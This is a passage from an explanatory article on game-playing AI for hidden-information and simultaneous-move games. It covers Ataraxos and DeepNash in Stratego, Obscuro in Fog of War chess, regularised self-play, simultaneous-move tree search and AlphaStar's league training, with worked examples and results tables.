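With a gap of 172 rating points, the weaker player scores about 27% in a match, and with a gap of 1,169 it wins about one game in 800. Student of Games still played chess slightly better than the engine Stockfish 8 when Stockfish had four processor threads and one second per move. In Go, it was rated over 1,000 points above Pachi, an older program. Schmid and colleagues estimated that it played Go at the level of a top amateur or possibly a professional, based only on games between programs.

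Schmid and colleagues suspect that CFR's generality makes it less efficient than AlphaZero's search when nothing is hidden. Each simulation in AlphaZero follows one path through the tree, whereas each round of CFR updates the whole growing tree, so the time grows with the square of the number of rounds. To save time in chess and Go, Student of Games added ten positions between CFR updates. AlphaZero also carries its calculations over to the next move, while Student of Games starts each search afresh. Both programs trained on similar amounts of hardware, so a lack of computing power does not explain the gap. But nobody has tested how much each of these differences matters.

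Student of Games was not the best at poker either. ReBeL had beaten Slumbot by 45 ± 5 mbb/hand, and Supremus, an improved version of DeepStack, had beaten it by 176 ± 44. Student of Games considered only one bet size per hand, chosen at random between half the pot and the full pot, which may have weakened its play.

The clearest evidence for the method came from Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a fugitive around a map of London. They see what transport the fugitive uses each round but only occasionally where he is. PimBot, the strongest earlier program, samples possible locations and searches from them. Student of Games beat it using 400 simulations per move against PimBot's ten million. PimBot played no better with ten million than with one million.

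### A probability for every hidden holding

Both systems need a separate probability for every hidden hand or arrangement a player could have, given the public information. Each player has one possibility in chess, where nothing is hidden, and 1,326 in hold'em. In Stratego each player has over 10^33, about 30 orders of magnitude more than in hold'em. Storing one byte for each would take 10^21 terabytes, which better hardware cannot make feasible. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* identifies this requirement as the reason such methods have worked only when little is hidden.

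The same problem can arise even when each player's own uncertainty is fairly modest. The program must include positions that the opponent might consider possible, positions that the opponent might think the program considers possible, and so on. In hold'em this gives about 1.6 million combinations of hands. In Fog of War chess, a player may have narrowed the position down to a million possibilities, but Zhang and Sandholm calculate that the full set can reach 10^18. They show two seemingly unrelated positions that are linked by nine steps of "I think that you think" reasoning.

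Brown and colleagues acknowledged this limit in 2020, and Schmid and colleagues suggested sampling the hidden states instead of listing them. The leading programs for larger games have since done so. Obscuro keeps the growing tree but lets only one player explore at a time, and it works from a few hundred sampled positions. Sampling gives up the general guarantee, because a position the program ignores could matter. Ataraxos, the Stratego program, drops public belief states and uses a network to generate plausible arrangements of the opponent's pieces.

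Public belief states remain practical in hold'em, and Li and Huang's 2026 solver uses them. *BluffJAX* (2026), a set of hidden-information games for testing learning methods, includes ReBeL in its comparison. But ReBeL and Student of Games are no longer leading poker programs. GTO Wizard AI beat Slumbot by more than four times ReBeL's margin, and *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes it as the state of the art.

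Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, kept the protective limits of safe subgame solving without using an explicit subgame. Their program keeps training its network during the game, on hidden states sampled by another network. A small temporary network decides whether the opponent plays on or takes the fixed payoff. In Battleship, the program won over 80% of games against an opponent that did no extra training during play.

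## What works when there is too much hidden information to list?

Stratego has too many hidden arrangements for a program to store a probability for each one, as ReBeL and Student of Games do for poker hands. But a program can train a neural network that takes in what one player has seen and returns a probability for each legal move. The network plays against itself, and training raises the probability of moves that did better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. This policy-gradient method doesn't need a list of hidden states, but in games with hidden information it tends to cycle through strategies without settling on one.

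### Why self-play goes in circles

Suppose a program plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, and its opponent is a copy of itself. Rock beats scissors and loses to paper, so it earns 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 on average. Paper earns 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3, and scissors earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. A simple learning rule multiplies each probability by e^(η × value), where η is the step size, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With η = 1, the new strategy is 44.3% rock, 39.7% paper and 16.0% scissors.

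Paper has gained probability, as it should, but the strategy has moved away from the even mixture. The product of the three probabilities is 1/27, or about 0.037, for the even mixture and smaller for any other. Here it falls from 0.0300 to 0.0282, and the rule lowers it at every step. The three values always add up to zero, so multiplying by the exponentials leaves the product unchanged. But the multiplied probabilities add up to more than 1 (here 1.021), so rescaling them to add up to 1 shrinks all three. As paper becomes common, scissors starts to do well, and then rock, and the strategy circles the equilibrium in ever wider loops.

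CFR has the same problem and solves it by playing the average of its past strategies. A program with a large network would have to keep its old versions, or train another network to imitate their average. Regularisation is cheaper. It penalises the program for straying from a reference strategy, called the magnet, which often just plays at random. Magnetic mirror descent, which Samuel Sokota and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the update

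new probability ∝ [old probability × magnet probability^(ηα) × e^(η × value)]^(1/(1 + ηα)),

where α is the strength of the magnet and ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. If α is 0, this is the simple rule again. The table shows one step with η = 1, α = 0.5 and a magnet that plays each action a third of the time. The magnet's factor is then the same for all three actions and drops out in the rescaling, which leaves only the power 1/1.5 = 2/3.

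| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.0300 |
| Value | −0.1 | +0.3 | −0.2 | |
| Old probability × e^value | 0.452 | 0.405 | 0.164 | |
| Simple rule (rescaled) | 0.443 | 0.397 | 0.160 | 0.0282 |
| Third row to the power 2/3 | 0.589 | 0.547 | 0.299 | |
| With the magnet (rescaled) | 0.410 | 0.381 | 0.208 | 0.0326 |

Scissors gains slightly despite having the lowest value, because the magnet pulls rare actions up. Repeating such steps brings the program to the even mixture. Near that mixture, each step removes about 23% of the remaining distance, whereas without a magnet the distance grows by about 15% per step. A weaker magnet needs smaller steps. With α = 0.1, the distance still grows by about 5% per step unless η is below roughly 0.6.

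In rock-paper-scissors, the magnet doesn't pull the program away from the equilibrium, because the even mixture is the equilibrium. In most games it does. For example, if a win counts double whenever either player shows scissors, the equilibrium is 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors. With a random magnet of strength α = 1, the update stops changing the strategy at 42.7% rock, 30.6% paper and 26.7% scissors. With α = 0.1, it stops at 41.3%, 38.6% and 20.1%. A program can get closer to the equilibrium by gradually weakening the magnet while taking smaller and smaller steps, or by moving the magnet.

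### DeepNash

DeepMind's DeepNash, which Julien Perolat and colleagues published in Science in 2022, moves the magnet, the reference strategy that the program is penalised for departing from. Its method, regularised Nash dynamics, builds the penalty into the payoffs. If the magnet plays a move 25% of the time and the program plays it 50% of the time, the program loses α × ln 2 whenever it makes that move, where α sets the strength of the penalty. The opponent gains the same amount, so the game stays zero-sum. The magnet slowly follows the program's strategy. If the program settles on the magnet itself, all the penalties are zero, and the strategy is an equilibrium of the original game.

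In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 games against people on the website Gravon, which ranked it in the site's top three but not first. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota and colleagues argue that this overstated its strength. Most serious players had already left Gravon, and DeepNash's opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for its weaknesses. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, but most of the highest-ranked players who tried it beat it.

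DeepNash chose its moves directly from its network, without searching during play. According to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), DeepMind could not make search work with so many hidden arrangements, and nobody knew whether it was worth trying. Later work suggests that it was. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model* (2025) added search to DeepNash's learning method and won up to 80% of games against the same method without search. Some decisions in those games involved more than 10^18 states.

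### How Ataraxos learned

Sokota's team, which included Gabriele Farina, built Ataraxos on the same foundation as DeepNash, with self-play from scratch and a magnet. Ataraxos has three networks. The setup network places the 40 pieces one square at a time. The move network chooses moves and predicts whether the player will win, lose or draw. The belief network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces and is used only for search.

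Ataraxos weakens the magnet during training instead of moving it. For moves, the magnet picks a movable piece at random and then one of that piece's legal moves at random. This stops Scouts, which can move any number of squares, from dominating the mixture. The magnet's strength in training round t is 0.05/t^0.3, so it falls from 0.05 to about 0.002 over roughly 42,000 rounds. The learning rate, which controls how far each round changes the network, stays at its maximum for about the first 2,300 rounds and falls to a twentieth of that by about round 35,000. Ataraxos also limits how much the probability of any move can change in one round.

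Sokota and colleagues compare a strategy's randomness to a reserve of energy. If the magnet weakens too slowly, the program does not reach its full strength. If it weakens too fast, the program improves quickly at first, but then its play becomes predictable, it stops learning and opponents can often exploit it easily. In tests with three training runs per setting, keeping the learning rate or the magnet strength constant made a substantial difference to playing strength.

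Two other choices saved a lot of computation. Training used only the moves whose results differed most from the network's predictions, at most a quarter of the total. This made each round about 2.5 times faster, and the network also learned more from each game, for reasons the team does not fully understand. The team also wrote a Stratego simulator that runs entirely on graphics processors and is designed to reach about ten million board updates a second.

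| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | about 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Training examples | 5–10 trillion | about 50 billion |
| Hardware | 1,024 nodes of Google's TPU chips, 2–3 months | 16 H100 graphics processors for a week, plus 4 for four days |
| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3–4.5 million | under $8,000 |

The DeepNash estimate rests partly on one developer's memory of how long the run took and which type of chip it used. Even if the estimate is several times too high, the gap is very large.

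### Searching with guessed pieces

The belief network was trained on self-play games, where the true identity of every piece is available. It predicts the opponent's hidden pieces one at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account, so Ataraxos can draw plausible arrangements from it without listing them all. Before each move, Ataraxos searches as follows.

1. Draw a set of arrangements from the belief network, about 1,000 divided by the number of legal moves. With 20 legal moves, that is 50 arrangements.
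2. Try every legal move on every arrangement, and let the move network play both sides until 40 turns have passed.
3. For each legal move, average the move network's estimates of the final positions, on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win).
4. Apply the magnetic update once to these averages, with the move network's probabilities as the old ones, and pick a move at random from the result.

Search is one more training step, applied only to the current decision. This step can be much larger than one in training, because it doesn't change the strategy in other positions and uses more accurate values. The settings correspond to η = 50 and α = 0.002. If the network gives two moves equal probability and their averages differ by 0.05, the better move gets about 91% and the other 9%.

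Sokota and colleagues changed one part of the search at a time and rated each version.

| Version | Elo | Seconds per move |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 2095 | 0.004 |
| Full search | 2218 | 1.26 |
| 10 turns ahead, 200 playouts instead of 1,000 | 2169 | 0.26 |
| Guesses that assume the opponent has played at random | 2148 | 1.07 |
| No magnet | 2174 | 1.26 |
| No tie to the move network | 1733 | 1.26 |

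Search adds 123 points, which corresponds to a score of about 67% against the network alone. Searching with a fifth of the playouts, to a quarter of the depth, gives more than half of this gain. The belief network accounts for about 70 points. The magnet's contribution is less certain because the margins of error with and without it overlap.

The last row shows the result of search without the tie to the network. A difference of 0.05 between two averages would then favour the higher-scoring move by e^25 to 1, so the program would nearly always play the top-scoring move, however unreliable its lead. The playouts assume that the opponent plays like Ataraxos, so search that relies on them completely exploits quirks of the move network that other opponents do not share. It ends up 362 points below the network it started from, which corresponds to a score of about 11%. Treating estimated probabilities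 as fixed carried the same danger in Coin Toss.

### The Stratego matches

In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer had three weeks for the match and received $1,000 plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He knew that the program would not adapt, so he could safely repeat any trick that worked. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who had also worked on DeepNash, considered this a large handicap for Ataraxos.

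If the 16 games with a winner had been independent coin flips, Ataraxos would have had a 17 in 65,536 chance, or about 0.00026, of winning at least 15. This figure is a rough guide because Niemeijer could change his play from game to game, so the games were not independent, though a player who is learning an opponent's habits should do better over time. Visitors to the 2025 world championship played another 40 games against Ataraxos, which won 38.

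Barrage Stratego is a faster variant with eight pieces per side and more luck. The belief network was still training when the matches began, so Ataraxos played the first three series without search.

| Opponent (world rank) | Search | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg (4) | no | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Sébastien Crot (3) | no | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Pim Niemeijer (1) | no | 26 | 21 | 3 |
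| Pim Niemeijer (1) | yes | 31 | 14 | 5 |

Together, these results are far better than an equal player would achieve by luck. The first series against Niemeijer is not convincing alone, since an equal player would win at least 26 of 47 decisive games more than a quarter of the time. The improvement in the second series is consistent with the gain from search in ordinary Stratego, but 50 games are too few to confirm it.

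People who played Ataraxos said that its pieces were hard to read. It surrounds its flag with bombs only about two thirds of the time and often puts the flag in a back corner, which people find hard to defend. It uses some common bluffs less than people do, and uses other bluffs that they consider far too risky. It is also more willing than people are to accept an early draw when attacking would be a losing gamble.

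Ataraxos never played DeepNash. Sokota's team offered to build whatever a match required, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked. Ataraxos is probably much stronger, since Niemeijer beat DeepNash in 2023 but won only one of 20 games against Ataraxos, though the size of the gap is unknown. Nobody has measured how exploitable either program is, because Stratego is too large for a best-response calculation. Twenty games gave Niemeijer some chance to find a weakness in Ataraxos, but far less than the professionals had in 120,000 hands against Libratus.

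The same design also set records in Hanabi and in the Chinese card game dou dizhu.

### Obscuro

Obscuro, the Fog of War chess program, relies almost entirely on search. Zhang and Sandholm had it evaluate positions with Stockfish 14, an engine for ordinary chess, instead of training a network for it, and ran it on consumer hardware. Fog of War chess has no check, and a player wins by capturing the king, so a player can lose at once to a piece they never saw.

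A player's information set in Fog of War chess is usually small enough to keep in memory, unlike in Stratego. Obscuro stores every position that fits what it has seen, but it cannot reason about all of them before each move.

1. Draw a few hundred of the possible positions at random.
2. Combine them with the game tree left over from the previous move, and remove positions that are too remote.
3. Run predictive CFR+ on this tree while other processor threads keep adding positions to it, as in growing-tree CFR.
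4. When time runs out, stop growing the tree, let CFR continue a little longer, and choose a move.

Step 2 limits the chains of "I think that you think" reasoning that make the set of relevant positions so large. Obscuro removes a position once it knows that the opponent knows that Obscuro has ruled it out. This drops positions connected to the real one only by longer chains. Obscuro can still use the remaining positions to reason about what the opponent can and cannot see, so it can bluff. Older programs for hidden-information chess sometimes assumed that the opponent saw everything, which makes bluffing pointless.

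When the algorithm expands the tree, one player explores moves that look promising or untested while the other follows the current CFR strategy, and they swap roles each time. This saves work by skipping positions that neither player would try to reach, since those don't affect the equilibrium. Zhang and Sandholm proved that growing the tree this way finds an exact equilibrium if it runs forever, but their proof does not cover step 2.

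Obscuro also limits its randomness. It randomizes among at most three moves, and only if the estimated value of its calculated strategy is at least as high as its estimate before the turn.

| Opponent | Games | Obscuro's score |
|---|---|---|
| Previous best program | 1,000 | 85.1% |
| People rated 1450–2006 on chess.com | 100 | 97% |
| Top-ranked player (rated 2318) | 20 | 80% (16 wins, 4 losses) |
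| Obscuro choosing freely among its moves | 1,000 | 70.2% |
| Obscuro with part of the old strategy frozen | 1,000 | 58.0% |
| Obscuro with both players exploring | 10,000 | 53.3% |
| Obscuro with a crude evaluation | 1,000 | 81.9% |

The match against the top player lasted two days, so he could analyse the first ten games overnight. An equal player would get a result this lopsided about once in 85 matches. Zhang and Sandholm had excluded 17 other games against weaker players, for reasons such as lost connections and opponents who were clearly losing on purpose.

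The crude evaluation counts only pieces and visible squares, and would be far too weak for ordinary chess. Obscuro still scored 55% with it against the previous best program, so much of its advantage over that program comes from the search. More time helps, but with diminishing returns. Obscuro scored 56.4% with an eighth of a second per move against a copy of itself with a sixteenth, but only 52.3% with 16 seconds against a copy with 8.

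Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that their search has no general guarantee, because the positions it removes may matter, as the option to sell did in Coin Toss. Stockfish's estimates are another source of error, because it evaluates positions as if both players could see the whole board. Bridge programs similarly treated all cards as visible, but Obscuro uses this simplification only at the edge of the tree. The method also needs a list of every position the player considers possible, so it would not work in Stratego without a substitute for that list, such as a belief network.

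### Is self-play enough without the extra machinery?

According to MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists*, researchers long assumed that ordinary policy-gradient methods would do badly in games with hidden information, and that programs needed algorithms built on game theory. Several families of methods grew out of this assumption. Some trained networks to approximate CFR. Others kept a pool of past opponents, found the best response to some mixture of them, and added it to the pool. In training, the StarCraft II program AlphaStar played against a league that included programs trained only to find weaknesses in the others.

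Max Rudolph and colleagues tested the assumption in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. They compared the exploitability of many methods on standard test games and found that carefully tuned ordinary policy gradients with a simple regulariser matched or beat the specialised methods. Exploitability is the right measure for this question, but they could only use games small enough to calculate it exactly. Four of the researchers also worked on Ataraxos, so the two results are not fully independent.

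*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) provides evidence from another group. Lisý and Schmid had both worked on DeepStack, one of the main successes of the game-theoretic approach. Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players expand across a mostly hidden map and try to capture each other's base. Both players move simultaneously every half second. Each can see the opponent's total land and army size.

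The program trained for seven days on four graphics processors. It played only against its current self and learned only from wins and losses, with no human games and no search. At first it could not learn from full-size maps, because a random player almost never finds the enemy base. So Straka and colleagues started the bases two to six cells apart and moved them further apart as the program improved.

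The program played on the public ladder for two months, came first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games (82.5%). Over a slightly longer period, it beat the two highest-rated people by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. The researchers also recalculated every player's rating from 173,776 games in six different ways. The program came first each time, with more than 95% confidence in five of the six.

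Even without the extra machinery, the Generals.io program uses regularisation. It earns a bonus for keeping its play random, which has the same effect as a magnet that plays every action equally often. Magnetic mirror descent also penalises moving too far from the previous strategy. Straka and colleagues left out that penalty, and training stayed stable. They also tried three combinations of schedules for the learning rate and the bonus, with one run each, and found little difference. This need not conflict with the importance that Sokota's team gives to the schedule, because all three combinations gradually reduced both quantities, and the experiment did not test whether reducing them is necessary.

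Both groups gained from playing with a running average of the network's parameters instead of the latest version. In Generals.io, the average was about 65 Elo points stronger after the first few thousand rounds. Straka and colleagues suggest that it retains the ability to handle opponents that the latest version no longer meets in self-play. If so, it would work much like a pool of past opponents with almost no extra computing resources, but they did not test this explanation.

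Theory is catching up with these results. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (2024) proved that a policy-gradient method can reach a regularised equilibrium in self-play. Most earlier proofs covered strategies written as probabilities of whole sequences of actions, as in the sequence form, whereas a network gives the probabilities of actions at each decision. Kubicek and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Fivos Kalogiannis and Farina that extends convergence to strategies written as probabilities at each decision. None of these proofs shows how close a particular network comes to equilibrium in a game as large as Stratego.

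There is a stronger case for more computation during play than for more complicated training. Ataraxos's search takes a single update step, and its designers acknowledge that this limits how much it can gain from extra time. Kubicek and colleagues train during the game, which allows many steps. In the large games they tested, every version of their method beat the one-step method when both had the same amount of time. However, they applied the one-step method to their own networks and did not play against Ataraxos itself.

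Continued training can bring the circling back. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose that a nearly perfect strategy shows paper slightly too often. A program that trains against this strategy learns to play a mixture of scissors and paper, which an opponent can then exploit by always showing scissors. Kubicek and colleagues found that a magnet that followed the strategy during play allowed this to happen, while a fixed one kept the strategy close to equilibrium. They also proved a limit for games with a single simultaneous choice. If the starting strategies have exploitability ε, the largest payoff is 1 and the magnet's strength is α, exploitability after training with a fixed magnet is at most

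ε + √(4ε/α).

For ε = 0.01 and α = 0.1 this is about 0.64, so the guarantee is weak unless the starting strategies are excellent. The guarantee covers training on the whole game, but a program that trains separately at each decision can exceed the limit.

In small games, where Kubicek and colleagues could calculate exploitability exactly, training during play greatly improved weak strategies. When they started from their best strategies, training with the protective limits of safe subgame solving made play slightly worse in two of the three games. They suspect that training had too little time to settle and that its estimates were too noisy.

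## How should a program choose when both sides move at once?

In Generals.io, both players move at once. A network that picks moves directly needs no special treatment for this, since it already returns a probability for every move. Search is harder to adapt because chess-style search assumes that one side moves and the other replies, which gives wrong values when moves are simultaneous.

### A reply to a move nobody has seen

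Suppose one player chooses a row of this table while the other chooses a column, and the row player wins the number where the row and column meet. A negative number is a loss. Game theorists call this a matrix game.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Row 2 | −1 | 1 |

A program can treat a simultaneous-move game such as rock-paper-scissors as a game of alternating moves in which the first move is hidden. One player writes down a move and covers it before the other chooses, so the methods for hidden cards apply here too.

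Let p be the probability of row 1. The row player averages 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 against column 1 and −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p against column 2. The first average rises with p and the second falls, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at p = 2/5, where both are 1/5. By the same calculation, the column player should choose column 1 with probability 2/5, which holds the row player to an average of 1/5, the value of the game.

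If a search has the row player move first in full view, the column player can answer either row so that the row player loses 1, and the search returns −1. If the column player goes first, the row player can answer column 1 with row 1 and win 2, or answer column 2 with row 2 and win 1. The column player therefore shows column 2, and the search returns +1. Becker and Sunberg (2025) point out in *Simultaneous AlphaZero* that a turn-based version often favours the side that goes last, because that side can react. Besides returning bad values, the two searches give bad advice. The first rates both rows equally, and the second recommends that the column player show column 2 every time, which loses 1 per round once the row player notices.

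### Positions whose payoffs are other positions

Most games last more than one turn. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley extended matrix games to cover these by introducing stochastic games, which Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe as the first general dynamic model of a game. A stochastic game has a finite number of positions. On each turn, both players choose at once, and the current position and their two choices determine the first player's reward and the probability of moving to each position next.

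Each position is then a matrix in which each entry is the immediate reward plus the average value of the positions that may follow. If play can never return to an earlier position, a program can solve the last matrices first and use their values to fill in the earlier ones, as backward induction does in chess.

If play can return, a position's own value appears inside its matrix. Take a game with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), and suppose that whenever the players land on the 1, they toss a coin and play again if it shows heads. If v is the value of the game, the last entry is really 1 + v/2. The value of a matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, d) is 3d/(3 + d), for any positive d, so v must satisfy

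v = 3(1 + v/2) / (4 + v/2).

The solution is v = 1, and the row player should choose row 1 a third of the time. A program that ignored the replay would calculate a value of 3/4 and choose row 1 a quarter of the time.

Shapley's method finds the answer without solving the equation. It starts with the guess v = 0 and solves the matrix, which gives 0.75. Solving the matrix again with v = 0.75 gives 0.943, the next pass gives 0.987, and the results continue towards 1. Changing one entry of a matrix changes its value by at most the same amount, and the coin halves the effect of any error in v, so each pass at least halves the error. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* notes that Shapley assumed play would end sooner or later with probability 1, and this assumption makes the errors shrink. Mertens and Neyman (1982), in *Stochastic Games Have A Value*, covered games with finitely many positions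 and moves that never end and do not discount later rewards. Players of those games may need to remember earlier play, whereas in Shapley's games the current position is enough.

Coin Toss showed that a position has no value of its own when something stays hidden. In a stochastic game, the only hidden thing is the opponent's current choice, which both players see immediately afterwards. Each position therefore has its own value, and a program can search forward from it as in chess, as long as it solves a matrix game at every step.

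### Tree search with two choices at every step

For small games, a program can work backwards through the whole game tree and solve every matrix exactly. In *Algorithms for Computing Strategies in Two-Player Simultaneous Move Games*, Bošanský, Lisý and colleagues developed ways to skip parts of the tree that cannot affect the answer. Larger games need sampling, usually with Monte Carlo tree search. The program simulates thousands of games from the current position, using a selection rule to pick the moves at each position already in the tree. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program adds it to the tree, estimates its value (often by playing random moves to the end) and uses the result to update the positions that led to it.

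The standard selection rule is UCB (upper confidence bound). It adds a bonus for rarely tried moves to each move's average result so far, then picks the move with the highest total. The simplest adaptation to simultaneous moves, called decoupled UCB, gives each player a separate copy of the rule.

This need not find an equilibrium. Kovařík and Lisý (2018), in *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, cite a 2009 result by Shafiei and colleagues that UCB fails even in a game with a single simultaneous choice. The first matrix in this section shows what can go wrong. Suppose the two copies of the rule fall into a pattern of six rounds that keeps repeating:

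| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Average for the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | once (2) | once (−1) | 0.5 |
| Row 2 | once (−1) | three times (1) | 0.5 |
| Average for the column | 0.5 | 0.5 | |

The row player chooses row 1 only a third of the time instead of the optimal 2/5, and the average payoff is 0.5 when the game's value is 0.2. The averages still give neither player a reason to change, because each player's two options have the same average. If the column player had always chosen column 1 against the same row choices, they would have lost 2 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 0 over the six rounds instead of 3. The averages don't show this because column 1's average includes only the two rounds when the column player chose it. Row 1 came up in half of those rounds but in only a third of all rounds.

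Regret matching counts all six rounds, so it would give column 1 a regret of 3 and shift the column player towards it. A simulation shows the result of only one pair of moves, so the program has to estimate what the other moves would have earned. It does this by sometimes choosing at random and giving more weight to results from moves it rarely picks.

According to Lisy (2014), no earlier tree search for hidden-information games had been proved to reach the optimal strategy, even with unlimited time. Lisy, Kovarik and colleagues (2013), in *Convergence of Monte Carlo Tree Search in Simultaneous Move Games*, gave the first such proof for simultaneous moves. The proof requires enough random exploration and a selection rule whose average regret shrinks to nearly zero (Hannan consistency). Their search passed averages up the tree instead of the results of single simulations.

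In practice, programs pass the result of each single simulation up the tree, and five years later Kovařík and Lisý proved that Hannan consistency is then not enough to guarantee that the search approaches an equilibrium. They constructed a Hannan-consistent rule that leads the search to a strategy far from equilibrium. This can happen because the players lower in the tree are still learning, so the same pair of moves higher up can give different results at different times. A rule whose choices line up with those changes gets an unrepresentative sample. If the search instead passes up the average result of each pair of moves, it converges with any Hannan-consistent rule that explores enough, but it converged more slowly in their experiments. They also identified an extra condition under which the search that passes up single results converges, and found in tests that regret matching meets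 it.

The experimental evidence comes mostly from small games such as Goofspiel, a card game with little luck. Each player has the same set of numbered cards and secretly bids one of them for each prize card, which goes to the higher bidder. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Simultaneous Move Games with Applications to Goofspiel* compared several selection rules and found that regret matching and online outcome sampling, a sampling form of CFR that runs during play, did best. All the alternatives were less exploitable than UCB. Exploitability doesn't measure how often a program wins, though, and Kovařík and Lisý note that the most successful programs in competitions where the rules are new to every program used tree searches without guarantees.

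Becker and Sunberg combined regret matching with AlphaZero's training loop. A network learns the values of positions from earlier searches, and also learns the regrets, so a new search can start from a good guess instead of from zero. They proved a bound on how far this helps. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and a player has four moves, 100 rounds of ordinary regret matching guarantee an average regret of at most 0.4. Suppose the program also has regrets from 1,000 earlier rounds and counts each at half weight. The bound becomes

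4/√600 + (500/600) × e,

where e combines the network's error with the change in payoffs since those rounds. If e is 0.06, the bound is about 0.21. If e is above roughly 0.28, the head start makes the bound worse. They tested the method on a pursuit game and on a problem in which one satellite tries to keep track of another, and search with the learned guesses generally beat search without them.

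### Training against a population

When a game is too large for search alone, a program has to learn good strategies by playing, but self-play tends to cycle through the same strategies. The oldest remedy is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. In every round, each player chooses the best response to the average of the opponent's past play.

Suppose both players start the first matrix game with row 1 and column 1. The column player then expects row 1 and switches to column 2. The row player keeps choosing row 1 until column 2 has come up twice, then changes to row 2 in the fourth round. The column player stays with column 2 as long as row 1 makes up more than 2/5 of the row player's past moves. After eight rounds its share is 3/8, and the column player switches back. Row 1's share keeps swinging around 2/5, and each swing takes longer. Julia Robinson proved in the same year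 that both players' shares converge to an equilibrium in every such game. As with CFR, only the averages are guaranteed to converge.

The double-oracle method, as Bošanský explains in *Solving Extensive-form Games with Double-oracle Methods*, restricts the game to a few strategies, solves that smaller game, adds each player's best response to the solution, and repeats until there are none left to add. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that starts with rock adds paper, then scissors, and then stops. In a large game, it may stop after adding only a small share of all possible strategies.

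In 2017, Marc Lanctot and colleagues adapted this to games where nobody can compute a best response exactly, in a method called policy-space response oracles.

1. Start with a small pool of trained networks.
2. Play every pair of them against each other and put the average results in a matrix.
3. Solve the matrix to get a mixture over the pool.
4. Train a new network against opponents drawn from that mixture, add it to the pool and return to step 2.

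The mixture in step 3 determines the type of training. Always choosing the newest network gives ordinary self-play, weighting all past networks equally gives something close to fictitious play, and using the equilibrium of the matrix gives the double oracle method.

The main objection to a pool is the amount of computation it needs. Each new member requires its own training run, and a pool of 50 has 1,225 pairings to measure. Randomising is also awkward, because a player who draws one network for the whole game can mix only between complete ways of playing. Bluffing independently in ten situations, each with two options, might require many networks that differ only in their combinations of choices.

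Population play also complicates the ranking of programs, because an average can hide a bad matchup that an opponent who is free to choose will look for. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compares training recipes for a card game with chance and hidden information. One recipe produced a program that ranked second by Elo rating, although it won 76% of its games against its easiest opponent and only 37% against its hardest. In a playoff among 20 programs, it won only 8 of its 19 matches and finished ninth. The champion, from another recipe, won all 19 of its playoff matches and scored between 49% and 70% against every opponent in the larger rating tournament.

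### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight over a map they can only partly see. In 2019 it was the most ambitious test of population training. DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, then improved in a league of 12 learning programs, four for each of the game's three races. The three main agents, one per race, trained against themselves and past versions of everyone in the league, with more games against the opponents that beat them most often. Three main exploiters trained only to beat the current main agents, and six league exploiters trained to find weaknesses in the whole league.

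An exploiter only had to find one trick that beat a main agent, and that agent then kept facing the trick until it learned to counter it. Oriol Vinyals and colleagues reported in Nature that a version trained by self-play alone earned a high rating but lost more often to its own earlier versions. The league trained for 44 days, with 32 of Google's TPU chips for each learning program, and stored almost 900 past versions.

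In January 2019 an early version of AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each. Viewers objected to the conditions. AlphaStar could see every visible part of the map at once, while people must move a camera. It acted more slowly than the professionals on average, but in battles it reached bursts of well over 1,000 accurate actions a minute and won some fights by moving individual units in ways no person could. Komincz then won a live game against a version that had to use a camera, though it had trained for only about a week.

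The version described in Nature used the camera and could take at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. It played anonymously on the public ladder and reached the top league, Grandmaster, with all three races, placing above 99.8% of ranked players. The new conditions resolved the complaint about the camera but only partly resolved the one about speed. A limit of 264 actions a minute is a human pace, but people waste or misplace many of their actions. As with DeepNash on Gravon, the ladder opponents did not know they faced a program and had no chance to study it. Nobody measured its exploitability, and it did not play a long match against the world's best players under the final rules.

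AlphaStar's league worked, but later programs cast doubt on whether training needs one. The Generals.io program trained only against its current self, with a tiny fraction of the computation, and reached first place against people. Generals.io is a simpler game than StarCraft II, so this result doesn't show how much of AlphaStar's strength came from the exploiters.

### Competitive Pokémon

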